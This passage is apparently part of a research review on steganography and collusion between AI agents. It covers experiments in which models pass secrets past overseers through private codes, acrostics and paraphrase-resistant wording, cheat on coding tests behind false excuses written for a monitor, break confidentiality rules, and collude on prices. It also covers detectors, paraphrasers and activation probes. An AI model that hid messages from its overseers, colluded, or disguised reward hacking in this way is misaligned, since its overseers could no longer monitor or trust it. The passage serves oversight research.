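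The second and third rows differ a great deal, although each sentinel faced two unfamiliar words. Unlike the sentinel in the second row, the one in the third also knew the other pair. If the receiver used both pairs equally often, half the texts would end on a word this sentinel knew. Getting those right and guessing on the others would give a gain of 0.25. It gained 0.37, so it must have used information from the rest of the text, perhaps by working out the new words from the familiar ones around them. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to measure a sentinel's strength, because counting the codewords it knows is not enough.

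The gap also shrank when the sentinel reasoned for longer. Anwar and colleagues gave the texts with "Sun" and "Moon" to two other models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and gradually increased how long they reasoned before answering. The smaller gap does not by itself show that the sentinel broke the code, because with enough reasoning it can solve the coin problem without reading the text. The researchers therefore had GPT-5-mini check whether the sentinel's reasoning included the meanings of the codewords. The meanings appeared more often as reasoning time increased, so at least part of the improvement probably came from breaking the code.

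They also trained a small model to reword the texts so that the gap shrank while the receiver's answers stayed the same. It nearly closed the gap by making the texts more useful to the sentinel. A similar model trained without that goal did not. Unlike the paraphrasers in the loan experiment, which could only destroy a code or leave it in place, this model translated the texts for the sentinel.

These results show that the codewords gave the receiver private access, at least against a sentinel that had to answer at once, but not that the codewords looked innocent. In another test, Anwar and colleagues gave one copy of a model its original reasoning and another copy the same reasoning with every word in a simple letter cipher. The normalised gap was 1, the maximum, even though the enciphered version was obviously not ordinary English.

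The disagreement is therefore mainly about what the word means. The three definitions give different answers for the same texts:

| Text | Gets past its overseer and is used | Conceals that anything is hidden | Helps the receiver more than an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Times" for a banned asterisk | Probably | No | Probably not |
| "Sun" and "Moon" for heads and tails | Yes, against a word filter | No | Yes, but less if the outsider has time to think |
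| A sign-off with an agreed meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Skaf and colleagues use the first test, Karpov and Schulz and colleagues use the second, and Anwar and colleagues use the third. Only the sign-off clearly passes all three tests.

### Cheating behind a harmless explanation

A model can also fool its overseer without encoding anything. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied models that could earn rewards on programming tasks by cheating. When they penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model learned to leave out such reasoning and kept cheating. In the example that Karpov calls gaslighting, the model makes up reasons why it doesn't need to implement a unit test, a small program that checks whether other code works.

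This is deception, not a channel, because no receiver needs the text. Karpov argues that the model had already decided to cheat and wrote the excuse for the monitor to read. McCarthy and colleagues also note that this sort of cheating does not seem to need written reasoning. Schulz and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that nobody has shown that the model used the suppressed reasoning to compute anything. In Skaf and colleagues' terms, the reasoning was obfuscated but not shown to be load-bearing.

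An experimenter could test this by replacing the excuse with a different one and seeing whether the model cheats as often. If it does, the model didn't need the original wording. If it cheats less, the excuse may have helped, since a model that has just written that a test is unnecessary may be more inclined to skip it. Even then, the excuse would be a false statement that anyone could read, with no hidden meaning.

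Comparing what a sentinel and a receiver learn would not expose this kind of deception. They would learn equally little from a false excuse, so the steganographic gap would be about zero even though the monitor had been fooled. The evidence is in the model's code, which the roadmap proposes scoring on one set of tests that the model can see and another that it cannot. If its score on the visible tests keeps rising while its score on the hidden tests stalls or falls, the model is probably cheating, however reasonable its explanation sounds.

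## Incident reports whose wording revealed a secret

Dineen and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents could develop on their own something very like a sign-off with an agreed meaning. Neither agent received a codebook, and the two could settle on a code only by working together repeatedly. In earlier experiments, Motwani and colleagues had given GPT-4 its code words, and Anwar and colleagues had taught their six codes through training.

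### Four connections and a report that never changed

The sender worked for a security company and the receiver for one of its customers. In each round, one of four network connections was malicious, and only the sender knew which. It was told to keep this confidential and to write a one-sentence summary of a public incident report. The receiver read the summary and chose a connection to block. The pair earned a point if that connection was the malicious one, so the sender could raise the pair's score by breaking the confidentiality rule.

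The experimenters picked the malicious connection at random each time, but the report stayed the same. It covered only the state of the logs and the investigation, so a faithful summary did not help the receiver choose.

Both agents then found out whether the choice was right. The sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked, but nobody told the receiver which one it should have blocked. Each agent kept a record of its own past rounds, and any learning had to come from these records because the models' parameters did not change.

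Another copy of Sol acted as overseer. It saw the report and the proposed summary and had instructions to block disclosures, codes and any claim the report did not support. A simple program also rejected summaries that contained digits or the names of the connections.

Dineen and colleagues ran ten games of 60 rounds, then tested each pair 16 more times without adding to the records. The receivers began by guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time, and by the end they chose correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. The overseer approved every final summary.

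### What the controls rule out

To test whether the high score depended on the secret being carried in the summaries, the experimenters ran a control in which they kept the receiver's record but replaced every summary with the same standard reply. Accuracy fell to 27.5 per cent, so the information must have come from the summaries and not, for example, from a pattern in the order of the malicious connections.

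In another control, the receiver got the original summaries but not its record, so it knew the task and the four options but had no experience of this sender. It chose correctly 26.2 per cent of the time. A semantic hint or a familiar euphemism should have worked even without that experience.

The newcomer is in effect a sentinel. Relative to a 25 per cent baseline, the receiver gained 73.8 percentage points from the summaries and the newcomer gained 1.2, a normalised steganographic gap of about 0.98. Unlike some sentinels in Anwar and colleagues' tests, this one was the same model as the receiver and had the same instructions, so a difference in skill or willingness cannot explain the gap.

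In the last control, the receiver kept its record but got a summary that the sender had written for a different connection in the same game. In all 160 tests, it blocked the connection that the replacement summary was written for. The particular wording therefore determined its choice, and the receiver was not doing better just because the text looked familiar.

The differences in wording could be slight. In the first game, every summary ended with the same promise of further updates, and these phrases came before it:

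| Malicious connection | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amber | "under review, and the investigation remains ongoing" |
| Birch | "the assigned investigation team continues its review" |
| Cedar | "the assigned team continues investigating" |
| Dune | "the investigation team remains assigned" |

With its record, the receiver got all 16 of this game's final tests right. Without it, the receiver got six.

The Amber wording slightly breaks the rules because it describes the logs as under review, while the report described them only as available for review. The overseer should have blocked the summary. If such additions had carried the secret, the result would count as overseer exploitation. Dineen and colleagues therefore checked 320 final summaries, half by Sol and half by GPT-5.6 Terra, which was nearly as successful as Sol in the sender role. Sol wrote in 42 summaries that somebody was already reviewing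 or investigating the logs. Another 48, from both senders, contained less clear additions, and four spelled a connection's name with the first letters of their opening words.

Excluding all of these left 228 summaries. Receivers read 220 of them (96 per cent) correctly with their records and 63 (28 per cent) without. So the final choices did not depend on extra claims or on that kind of acrostic. The extra claims may still have helped the pairs establish their codes, because the screening did not remove them from the receivers' records. The screening also did not identify which words the receivers relied on.

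### How a code can start from nothing

In Roger's experiment with film reviews, a new pair gained almost nothing from a small accidental link between word and colour. Sol has an advantage because it can look back at individual rounds. If the sender happens to write "remains assigned" when Dune is malicious, and the receiver happens to block Dune, each agent can find that success in its record and repeat its part next time.

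Both agents' records mattered in a simpler version of the task, which had no overseer. The sender chose among four ready-made sentences, all reporting that an inspection had ended with nothing left to do, and the receiver guessed a value from 0 to 3. After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol agents were right about 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 24.7 per cent when the receiver never had a record, and 38.8 per cent when the sender had none.

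Feedback also improved accuracy. After eight rounds, one set of pairs was right 53.8 per cent of the time. Dineen and colleagues then continued each game from the same records, both with and without feedback. Sixteen rounds later, accuracy was 87.5 per cent with feedback and 58.1 per cent without it.

One bit of feedback per round is enough for a receiver if the sender is consistent. Suppose each sentence always stands for the same one of four values. A receiver that guesses at random, drops each meaning that fails and keeps the one that works will be right, on a sentence it has already seen n times, with probability

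min[(n + 1)/4, 1].

By the fourth time a wording appears, this method cannot be wrong, and its accuracy averages about 99 per cent after 24 rounds. It is more surprising that Sol's senders were consistent enough to learn from, even though their instructions forbade disclosure. Consistency matters even more when senders write freely, because the same method would stay at 25 per cent if a sender spread its choices evenly over a trillion possible sentences. Sol's senders must have reused a few wordings, or written variations similar enough for the receiver to recognise.

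A sender that repeated whatever had earned a point would produce the same pattern, so the results do not establish that Sol meant to break the rule.

Other researchers have given agents more help. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents invented a code from short strings of letters. They were told to develop conventions, saw the right answer after every round, and had nothing to hide. Their most reliable set-up reached about 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

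Sol did not always succeed either. In an earlier confidential task, only two of 20 pairs met the researchers' standard for having formed a code, whereas all seven pairs did in a task that allowed the sender to signal. The confidentiality rule may not explain the difference, because the two tasks also differed in their reports, overseers and feedback to the sender. The incident task was developed from the earlier confidential task, which suggests that the result depends on details of the set-up.

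### Signals that a newcomer could read

Agents in the same study could understand some messages without shared experience, like the weather sentences that fresh copies of Sol already interpreted the same way. In another test, two Sol agents had to coordinate on 64 sentences, each containing a meaningless eight-letter tag. Before any learning, the receiver was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent expected from guessing. Alphabetical order gives both agents an obvious way to match tags to numbers.

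Game theorists call a choice that stands out in this way a focal point, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point can act as a ready-made code. The tags would look like a private code to a person, but a third copy of Sol that knew the task might be able to read them.

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked agents to devise covert languages for referring to images. On one set of images, receivers that had worked out the language separately from the sender still did better than an overseer, by 12 points for GPT agents but only 2 and 4 points for two other models. The overseer did not know that a covert language was in use, which may explain part of each margin.

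One incident game also used a code that was mostly readable. Claude Opus 5, as sender, encoded the finding in the first letters of adjectives, and the receiver identified 13 of 16 findings without its record. The overseer was the same model as this receiver but saw only the report and the summary, while the receiver knew that there were four connections and had to choose one. An overseer given the same list of connections and told to guess which one the summary pointed to might have caught the leak without seeing any earlier messages.

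Sol's codes were usually private to the pair, but not always. The newcomer's average of 26.2 per cent could hide a game that was easy to read, but there is little sign of one. Its scores across the ten games had a standard deviation of 11.3 points, and sixteen independent guesses per game would produce about 10.8. However, in one of three other Sol games, which served as a comparison for the rewording tests, the receiver got 11 of 16 right without its record.

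### Other senders

Most of the other senders failed. Sol was the receiver and overseer in every case:

| Sender | Final summaries delivered | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Opus formed a working channel in three of its ten games. Dineen and colleagues suggest that Sol and Terra may have crossed a threshold of ability. Luna's failure fits this, since it is the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*.

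Sonnet's score is harder to interpret because a rejected summary counted as a wrong choice, and nine in ten of its summaries never reached the receiver. When Sonnet picked from the four ready-made sentences instead, Sol identified the secret correctly 49 to 65 per cent of the time across separate sets of games. Sonnet could therefore link a secret to a wording, at least when it did not have to write text the overseer would accept. When the roles were reversed and Sonnet was the receiver, it gave the same answer in every final test and scored exactly 25 per cent.

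The OpenAI senders may also have had an advantage because the receiver and overseer were from the same model family. Testing Claude models in all three roles would help separate this advantage from general ability.

### Whether the overseer was simply weak

The overseer failed at part of its job by approving claims that the report did not support. A stricter overseer would have stopped those summaries. But apart from the code itself, the 228 screened summaries contained nothing that the overseer's instructions clearly told it to block.

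Being more intelligent would not have helped an overseer work out what a code like the one in the first game meant, because nothing in English links "remains assigned" to Dune. An overseer that collected many summaries could notice that the sender kept reusing four wordings, but it would still have 24 ways to match them to the four connections. The overseer lacked information, and Dineen and colleagues did not give an overseer the earlier messages and outcomes in any of the experiments.

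With only the latest eight rounds of that record, the receiver still made 95.6 per cent of its final choices correctly, and with 16 it did as well as with all 60. The record held only the summaries, the receiver's choices and whether each was right. Another copy of Sol given the same record and question should do about as well as the receiver. The code is hidden from anyone without the record, but a company that logs its agents' work may already have everything it needs to read it.

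The record has to come from the right pair. In the earlier task that allowed signalling, a receiver with another game's record was right only 19.6 per cent of the time. Similarly, according to *From partners to populations* (2021), a convention that people form with one partner does not necessarily transfer to another.

Human listeners also benefit from hearing the whole exchange. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment in which people matched picture cards to a partner's descriptions. The partners were almost always right. Silent listeners who heard every word were right about 80 per cent of the time in the first round and 90 per cent by the fourth, while those who joined in the third round reached only 68 to 73 per cent. Unlike the partners, the listeners could not ask questions. Sol's receiver could not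 either, so an overseer with the receiver's record would not be at that disadvantage.

Two simple decoders support this point, although Dineen and colleagues tried them only on the ready-made sentences. The first used only a tally of the receiver's past successes, choosing the guess that had most often been right after each sentence. On the final messages from Sonnet to Sol, it was almost as accurate as Sol, at 61.3 per cent compared with 64.7 per cent.

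The second decoder learned what each sentence meant from messages at the end of each game and their true values. On messages from around the fourth round, it was 9.7 points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time, so the sender's choices had begun to reveal the secret before the receiver could fully understand them. A wrong guess by the receiver is therefore poor evidence that a message is safe. Someone who keeps old messages may be able to read them once a few of the secrets come out.

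To separate what a message reveals from what the receiver understands, the paper defines the best accuracy that any reader could achieve if it knew the sender's habits. For four equally likely secrets, this is

V = ¼ Σ max q(m | s),

where q(m | s) is the probability that the sender writes message m when the secret is s. For each message, the formula takes the largest of these probabilities over the four secrets, then adds up the results. Suppose the sender has one wording for Amber, another for Birch and a third for both Cedar and Dune. V is then (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 75 per cent, even if the present receiver is still guessing.

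The security company could also check for a leak with the same kind of comparison as for the loan applications. It could give the sender the same record four times, changing only which connection is malicious. If the wording consistently changes with the finding, the summaries leak the finding, even if nobody can decode them yet.

An overseer that has the history but no outcomes may do much worse. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), two agents in a simulated workplace chat had to recognise each other as partners without giving themselves away. Some overseers read one message at a time, some kept notes, and some read the whole public conversation afterwards. When Gemini 2.5 Pro agents found their own way to signal, the overseers caught 17 to 45 per cent of the successful pairs, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary agents. Keeping notes gave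 no clear improvement in these games. Overseers given a description of the agents' typical strategies caught 27 to 54 per cent.

Those overseers could not see whom each agent had privately named as its partner, so they had no outcomes to compare with the messages. The agents' signals were also different, mostly suggestive remarks that fitted their ordinary work. In general, the history an outside reader is given affects what it can decode. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the outsider the public history but not the partner's private memory, so a code like Sol's might count as open if the outcomes are in the public history and private if they are in the partner's memory.

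### Rewording the summaries

Dineen and colleagues also had another copy of Sol reword the final summaries from the ten games. The receivers kept their records of the original wording. Their accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 per cent, still well above guessing.

The paraphraser also changed some of the facts. In 45 of the 160 summaries, it described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. In the first game, "under review" was part of the wording for Amber, so a change like this could replace one signal with another instead of removing it. In only 28 cases, the report fully supported the original summary and the rewording kept its facts. The receivers read all 28 of these originals correctly but only 12 of the rewordings (43 per cent), so changed facts alone do not explain the drop in accuracy.

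Three new pairs had their summaries reworded from the first round on. They learned more slowly than matched pairs without rewording, but by the end they were right 75, 87.5 and 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for each matched pair. Without its record, the receiver got 2, 0 and 6 of the 16 tests right in the three games.

The agents could communicate without their exact wording being preserved, because the receiver learned from the reworded summaries and the sender only had to find summaries that still differed after rewording. They could have done this through content, such as which fact a summary left out, since the meaning-based codes in the loan task also survived a paraphraser.

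The paraphraser's errors could also have carried the secret. In these three games, it inserted a mention of active log review 74 times. If it did so more often after some wordings than others, the sender could have learned to trigger the error. Only ten of the 48 final tests used a rewording that kept to the report and to the facts of the original. The receivers got nine of those right, but they also got six right with the standard reply, so ten cases are too few to settle whether a faithful paraphraser would have stopped the code.

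The standard reply is a stronger defence than rewording. It brought the established pairs down to 27.5 per cent, and it lost no useful information because the report never changed. But a real security company has news to pass on, and each of the sender's decisions about what to include could also carry a secret.

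## A simulated market with a planted code

Dineen and colleagues reworded messages in one experiment and removed the receiver's record in another. Denamganaï combines the two ideas in a single test. If a message carries a private code in its wording, rewording it should change what the intended receiver does but not what an outsider does. The test uses only actions, so an auditor doesn't have to decode anything or choose a question for both readers to answer, which the steganographic gap requires.

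Denamganaï tried the test on a code that two agents had been told to use in a simulated market. The experiment is a positive control, so it can show whether the test finds a code known to be there, but not whether agents would invent one.

### Open, coded and incentive-only collusion

Sellers can keep prices high by openly agreeing on a price, passing instructions in a private code, or sharing profits so that each gains by not undercutting the other. An overseer that reads their messages should catch an open agreement but may miss a code. If the sellers rely on shared profits alone, they don't need to discuss prices, so their messages won't reveal the collusion.

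The market comes from *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Each hour, sellers name an asking price for a lot of metal and buyers name a bid. A program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and if a bid is at least as high as the ask, the trade goes through midway between the two prices. A lot is worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. Each seller can also send a message, which the other sellers read an hour later. Denamganaï's markets had three sellers and three buyers, all played by DeepSeek v4-flash, and lasted ten hours.

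One seller was the sender and another was its partner, the intended receiver. Denamganaï ran ten markets in each of five conditions:

- **No collusion.** The pair had no private arrangement, and the sender made neutral remarks about the market.
- **Joint reward.** Private instructions told the pair that their bonuses depended on their combined profit. The sender's remarks stayed neutral.
- **Stated intention.** The pair had the joint reward, and the sender announced its price plans in plain words, such as "Sticking with my ask this hour".
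- **Code.** The pair had the joint reward, and the first letter of a neutral remark told the partner whether to hold or lower its price.
- **Code and stated intention.** The sender used the code and also announced a plan, which agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others.

A script wrote the sender's messages. Its neutral remarks came from a set of eight short comments, each with two versions that had the same meaning but different first letters, and the script chose between the versions at random. Because the joint-reward and code conditions used the same script, the code has perfect security in Cachin's sense, meaning that no overseer reading only the sender's messages could have told which pairs had the code.

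### Replaying the partner's decisions

Denamganaï saved the prompt the partner received each hour and sampled 40 hours per condition. The partner's model then answered each sampled prompt several more times, with the sender's latest message either unchanged or reworded. Denamganaï sorted the replies by whether they lowered, held, raised or withdrew the asking price.

A fresh copy of the model then took the partner's role as the outsider. It saw the same public history and messages but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. Leaving out the notes mattered because, in the code condition, they mentioned the code in all 40 sampled hours.

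Denamganaï measures the change with the total variation distance (TV). Here, TV is the absolute difference in the share of replies that take each action under two versions of the message, summed over all actions and halved. It is 0 if the two mixes of actions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common.

A model's replies vary even when its prompt doesn't, so some of the distance is noise. Denamganaï estimated the noise from a second batch of replies to the unchanged message and subtracted it. Averaged over the sampled hours, a listener's reaction to wording is

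TV(unchanged, reworded) − TV(unchanged, unchanged again),

and the final score is the partner's reaction minus the outsider's.

Suppose that in one hour each listener replies five times to each version:

| Listener | Message | Lower | Hold | Raise | Distance from first batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Unchanged | 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Partner | Unchanged again | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Partner | Reworded | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
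| Outsider | Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Outsider | Unchanged again | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Outsider | Reworded | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |

The partner's reaction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the outsider's is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the score for this hour is 0.6. The outsider sets higher prices than the partner throughout, but that doesn't affect the score, which compares each listener only with itself.

The replay has to reproduce the partner's behaviour, and the rewording has to remove the code without changing the meaning. When the original prompt was replayed, the most common reply matched the partner's original action in 84 per cent of hours in the first set of markets and 92 per cent in the second. The rewording changed the first letter of 236 of the 240 messages, and a model judged that 231 of the 240 kept their meaning. The same model did the rewording and the judging, so it may have missed its own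 mistakes.

### Scores with and without the code

The score was high whenever the pair had a code and close to zero otherwise. The last column gives the verdicts of an overseer that read every seller's messages.

| Condition | Score | 95% interval | Markets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
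| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with agreeing words | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 (both code-and-words rows) |
| Code, with conflicting words | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | |

In the first run of the code condition, the partner's reaction was 0.62 and the outsider's was zero, so the whole difference came from the partner. The 0.59 figure comes from a repeat run in which Denamganaï also told the outsider the partner's previous price, to make the two listeners more alike.

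The joint-reward condition rules out the explanation that private information alone makes a model sensitive to wording. The partner in that condition also had private instructions and notes that the outsider lacked, yet rewording made no difference to it. The same result means that the test cannot detect collusion driven only by incentives.

A score of 0.59 measures how far the partner's replies shift when the letter is removed, not the share of messages it obeyed. Suppose a partner always obeys the letter but, without one, holds half the time and lowers half the time. Removing an instruction to hold changes its replies from all "hold" to an even split, a distance of only 0.5. In the original markets with both signals, the partner followed the letter in 74 per cent of the hours when the plain words agreed with it and 57 per cent when they didn't, although the two scores are about the same.

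### Whether the outsider was listening

An outsider that ignored every message would also have a reaction of zero. The test would then show only that one listener used the messages and the other did not.

In the stated-intention condition, Denamganaï replaced the sender's message with others it might have sent, which could announce a different plan, and measured how far the outsider's replies to the real message departed from its average behaviour. The distance was 0.05 after correction for noise, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.10. So the outsider responded to what the sender said, but the score did not rise above zero, because rewording the message did not change the announced plan.

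A lower limit of 0.003 is weak evidence. The categories may have hidden some of the response, because they were based on how each price compared with the partner's previous one, and the outsider nearly always priced above that. When Denamganaï instead compared the outsider's prices with the outsider's usual price, the distance rose to 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20). An outsider may also understand a rival's announcement but not trust it.

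### Codes carried by meaning

Because the test relies on rewording, it cannot detect codes carried by a message's meaning, and the paraphrase test has the same limitation. A faithful rewording leaves such a code intact, so neither listener's actions change and the score is zero even if the pair uses the code every hour.

Agents can also signal through meaning without agreeing on a code. In the workplace chat that Kaushik and colleagues set up, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents had to find each other. They kept returning to one topic or proposed arrangements that needed two people, such as dual control of a system. Most such signals would remain after a faithful rewording. In groups of three, both agents identified each other in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

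Kaushik and colleagues explain the advantage with two thresholds. If E is the strength of the evidence in a message, the partner acts when E reaches θ_C and the overseer intervenes when E reaches θ_D. Any message with

θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

gets through and still works. The overseer may even understand the hint and lack enough evidence to act on it. In that case the message is a semantic hint that the overseer tolerated, and its approval tells us about its threshold, not its ability to read.

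Codes that agents form for themselves may also depend less on exact wording than Denamganaï's did. Denamganaï chose the first letter because rewording would remove it. In the incident-report experiment, for example, rewording did not stop the pairs from communicating. A code that depends less on wording will have a lower score.

The set-up has other limits. Denamganaï tested one model in one market, with a scripted sender and agents that did not expect the test. The replay edits only the latest message, so it could miss a convention spread over several messages. The outsider is a copy of the partner's model, so a convention that all copies share would affect both the partner and the outsider and lower the score. A high score does not prove collusion, since two agents with a harmless private shorthand would presumably get one too.

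### What an overseer's flag is worth

Denamganaï also asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether each market contained collusion. When the model read only the sender's messages, it answered "no" for all 50 markets. These included the ten in which the sender openly announced its prices and shared its profits with another seller, but one seller's announcement does not look like coordination on its own.

When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 44 of the 50 markets but never identified the colluding pair. It flagged 15 of the 20 markets that had a code and 29 of the 30 that didn't. The ratio of the two rates is

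0.75 / 0.97 ≈ 0.78,

so a flag was slightly more common where there was no code. A flag is evidence for a code only if this ratio is well above 1.

The overseer flagged nine of the ten markets labeled "no collusion," but that label meant only that nobody had told the sellers to collude. The unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors. Agrawal and colleagues had also found that GPT-4.1 sellers in their larger markets coordinated without being asked to when they could exchange messages. These sellers' asking prices stayed above the competitive price of $90 and became more alike over time. The overseer's flags were false alarms about a hidden agreement, but they may have been correct about open price talk.

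An overseer can also push sellers from open talk towards messages that look more like a code. In another of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, sellers could send no more than five characters after an overseer caught them colluding. Some then sent a single downward arrow. This is a semantic hint, because any reader who knows the sellers are discussing prices would understand it.

Two overseers can even reach opposite verdicts on the same messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents played blackjack and chatted at the table. In 20 games, one agent tracked the cards and used its chat to tell a second agent when to bet high. The pair invented a new way of signalling for each game. In 20 other games, no agent signalled.

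| Overseer | Games with signalling flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown collusion in committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown other card-counting signals | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

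Qwen and Gemma were equally poor overseers, since each flagged just one more game with signalling than without. Yet a study that used only Qwen might have reported that 19 of 20 signals were hidden, and one that used only Gemma might have reported that none were. Claude Sonnet 5 could not tell the games apart until it saw examples of similar signals, after which it made no mistakes, so the earlier failures did not mean that the chat was unreadable.

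Some of the signals were easy to understand. In one game, an enthusiastic remark meant the cards were favourable, which is a semantic hint. A question on any subject meant the second player should sit out, which is closer to a private code. Claude's perfect score shows that it could recognise signalling, but doesn't show that it could decode each message.

An overseer's approval means little unless the overseer sometimes objects, and its flags mean little unless it rarely flags innocent texts. Studies that report only how often an overseer approved suspect messages omit how often it flagged innocent ones. In the incident-report experiment, approval was somewhat informative because the same checks, though lenient with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped most of Claude Sonnet 5's final summaries.

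An overseer may also miss collusion because the text contains no sign of it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push for a particular option. In 57 per cent of attempts, none of these members argued for it in public before the vote, so they concealed their intentions without needing a code.

Conversely, a conversation can contain clear signals that have little effect. In Rose and colleagues' blackjack games, the correlation between the second player's bets and the card count averaged 0.42 but ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, so some pairs tried to collude and failed. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how far agents' actions fall short of what would be best for the group, which separates attempts that meaningfully change what agents do from those that barely change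 it.

### Detectors that read activations

Overseers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on its messages. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which they had told two of the four members to collude. They then tried several ways of combining the members' probe scores on other tasks.

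The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen case of collusion higher than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5. On the blackjack games, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, although the probes had not been trained on that kind of signalling.

The probes did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one task, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent was classed as colluding, typically for approving work it could not have verified. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, another scored 0.64, and three were at chance. In a second task, agents could share a forbidden solution on a message board. Scores there ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted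 a forbidden solution.

The labels may explain some of this weakness. An agent that approves work it cannot check may be careless rather than collusive, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which. Claude Sonnet 5 found explicit reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. A probe that detected only deliberate collusion would correctly not flag rounds where the agent was merely careless.

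Mohsin and Rahman found another possible reason. In the earlier tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions together with a note saying they had decided to refuse. The published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than chance. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the instructions were removed from the model's input.

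This problem affects Denamganaï's test less because the test measures what the partner does. A partner that knew the code but refused to follow it should score near zero.

Activations do seem to contain some information about the decision itself. When Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent the same instructions and let each choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instructions removed. Probes also scored 0.995 on agents that had acquired the goal of colluding through training and had no instructions for the probes to recognise. The researchers had still put that goal there, so the result doesn't show how well probes would find collusion that agents arrived at themselves. Even the probe trained on free choices caught only 45 per cent of collusion attempts when its threshold wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest groups.

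## What each kind of result implies for stronger overseers and stronger agents

The overseers in these experiments ranged from a list of forbidden strings to a copy of the agent. Future overseers should be better than most of them, but future agents should be better too. Which side gains depends on why a signal got past the overseer. An overseer can improve by reading more skilfully or by having more information, and only one of these helps catch some signals.

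| Kind of signal | If only the overseer improves | If only the agents improve | If both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer exploitation | Stops working once someone finds and repairs the flaw | They find more flaws, and sooner | The overseer probably gains, because a reader that understands the text has fewer flaws to find |
| Euphemism | Stops working once the overseer learns the usage | They know more obscure usages | The better-informed side gains, because the usage is public |
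| Semantic hint | Stops working if the overseer asks about the secret | They can manage with fainter hints | The overseer can keep up as a reader, but catching faint hints means more false alarms |
| Ciphered text | Easy to block already, because the disguise is visible | Their ciphers are harder to break | The overseer can still block it without reading it |
| Private code | Skill does little, but the agents' shared history may reveal the meaning | They agree on a code with less help | The result depends on who holds the history |
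| Perfectly secure code with a secret key | Nothing changes, because coded and innocent messages are equally likely | They can set one up without outside tools | Nobody who reads only the messages can gain |

### Matching the defence to the signal

A flaw in a filter is the easiest problem to fix, if the repair removes the cause. When Skaf and colleagues banned about 70 alternatives to the multiplication sign, their model used another. A language model reading the same reasoning would have recognized all the substitutes, including those nobody had thought to ban.

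To understand euphemisms and hints, an overseer needs knowledge and the right question. With both, an overseer as capable as the receiver should understand as much, but the receiver still has the advantage of knowing that the sender is signalling. Suppose one notice in a thousand hints at a rival bidder, and the overseer flags 90 per cent of hints and 1 per cent of innocent notices. It will raise about eleven flags per thousand notices, and on average only one will be correct. A company that finds so many false flags too costly will tolerate fainter hints, even if its overseer understands them.

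An overseer that blocks every text it can't read may also block harmless text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* notes that OpenAI's o3 model already uses ordinary words in odd ways in its reasoning, like a dialect. Anwar and colleagues give an example from o3 that such an overseer would block, though they consider it unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt to encode something.

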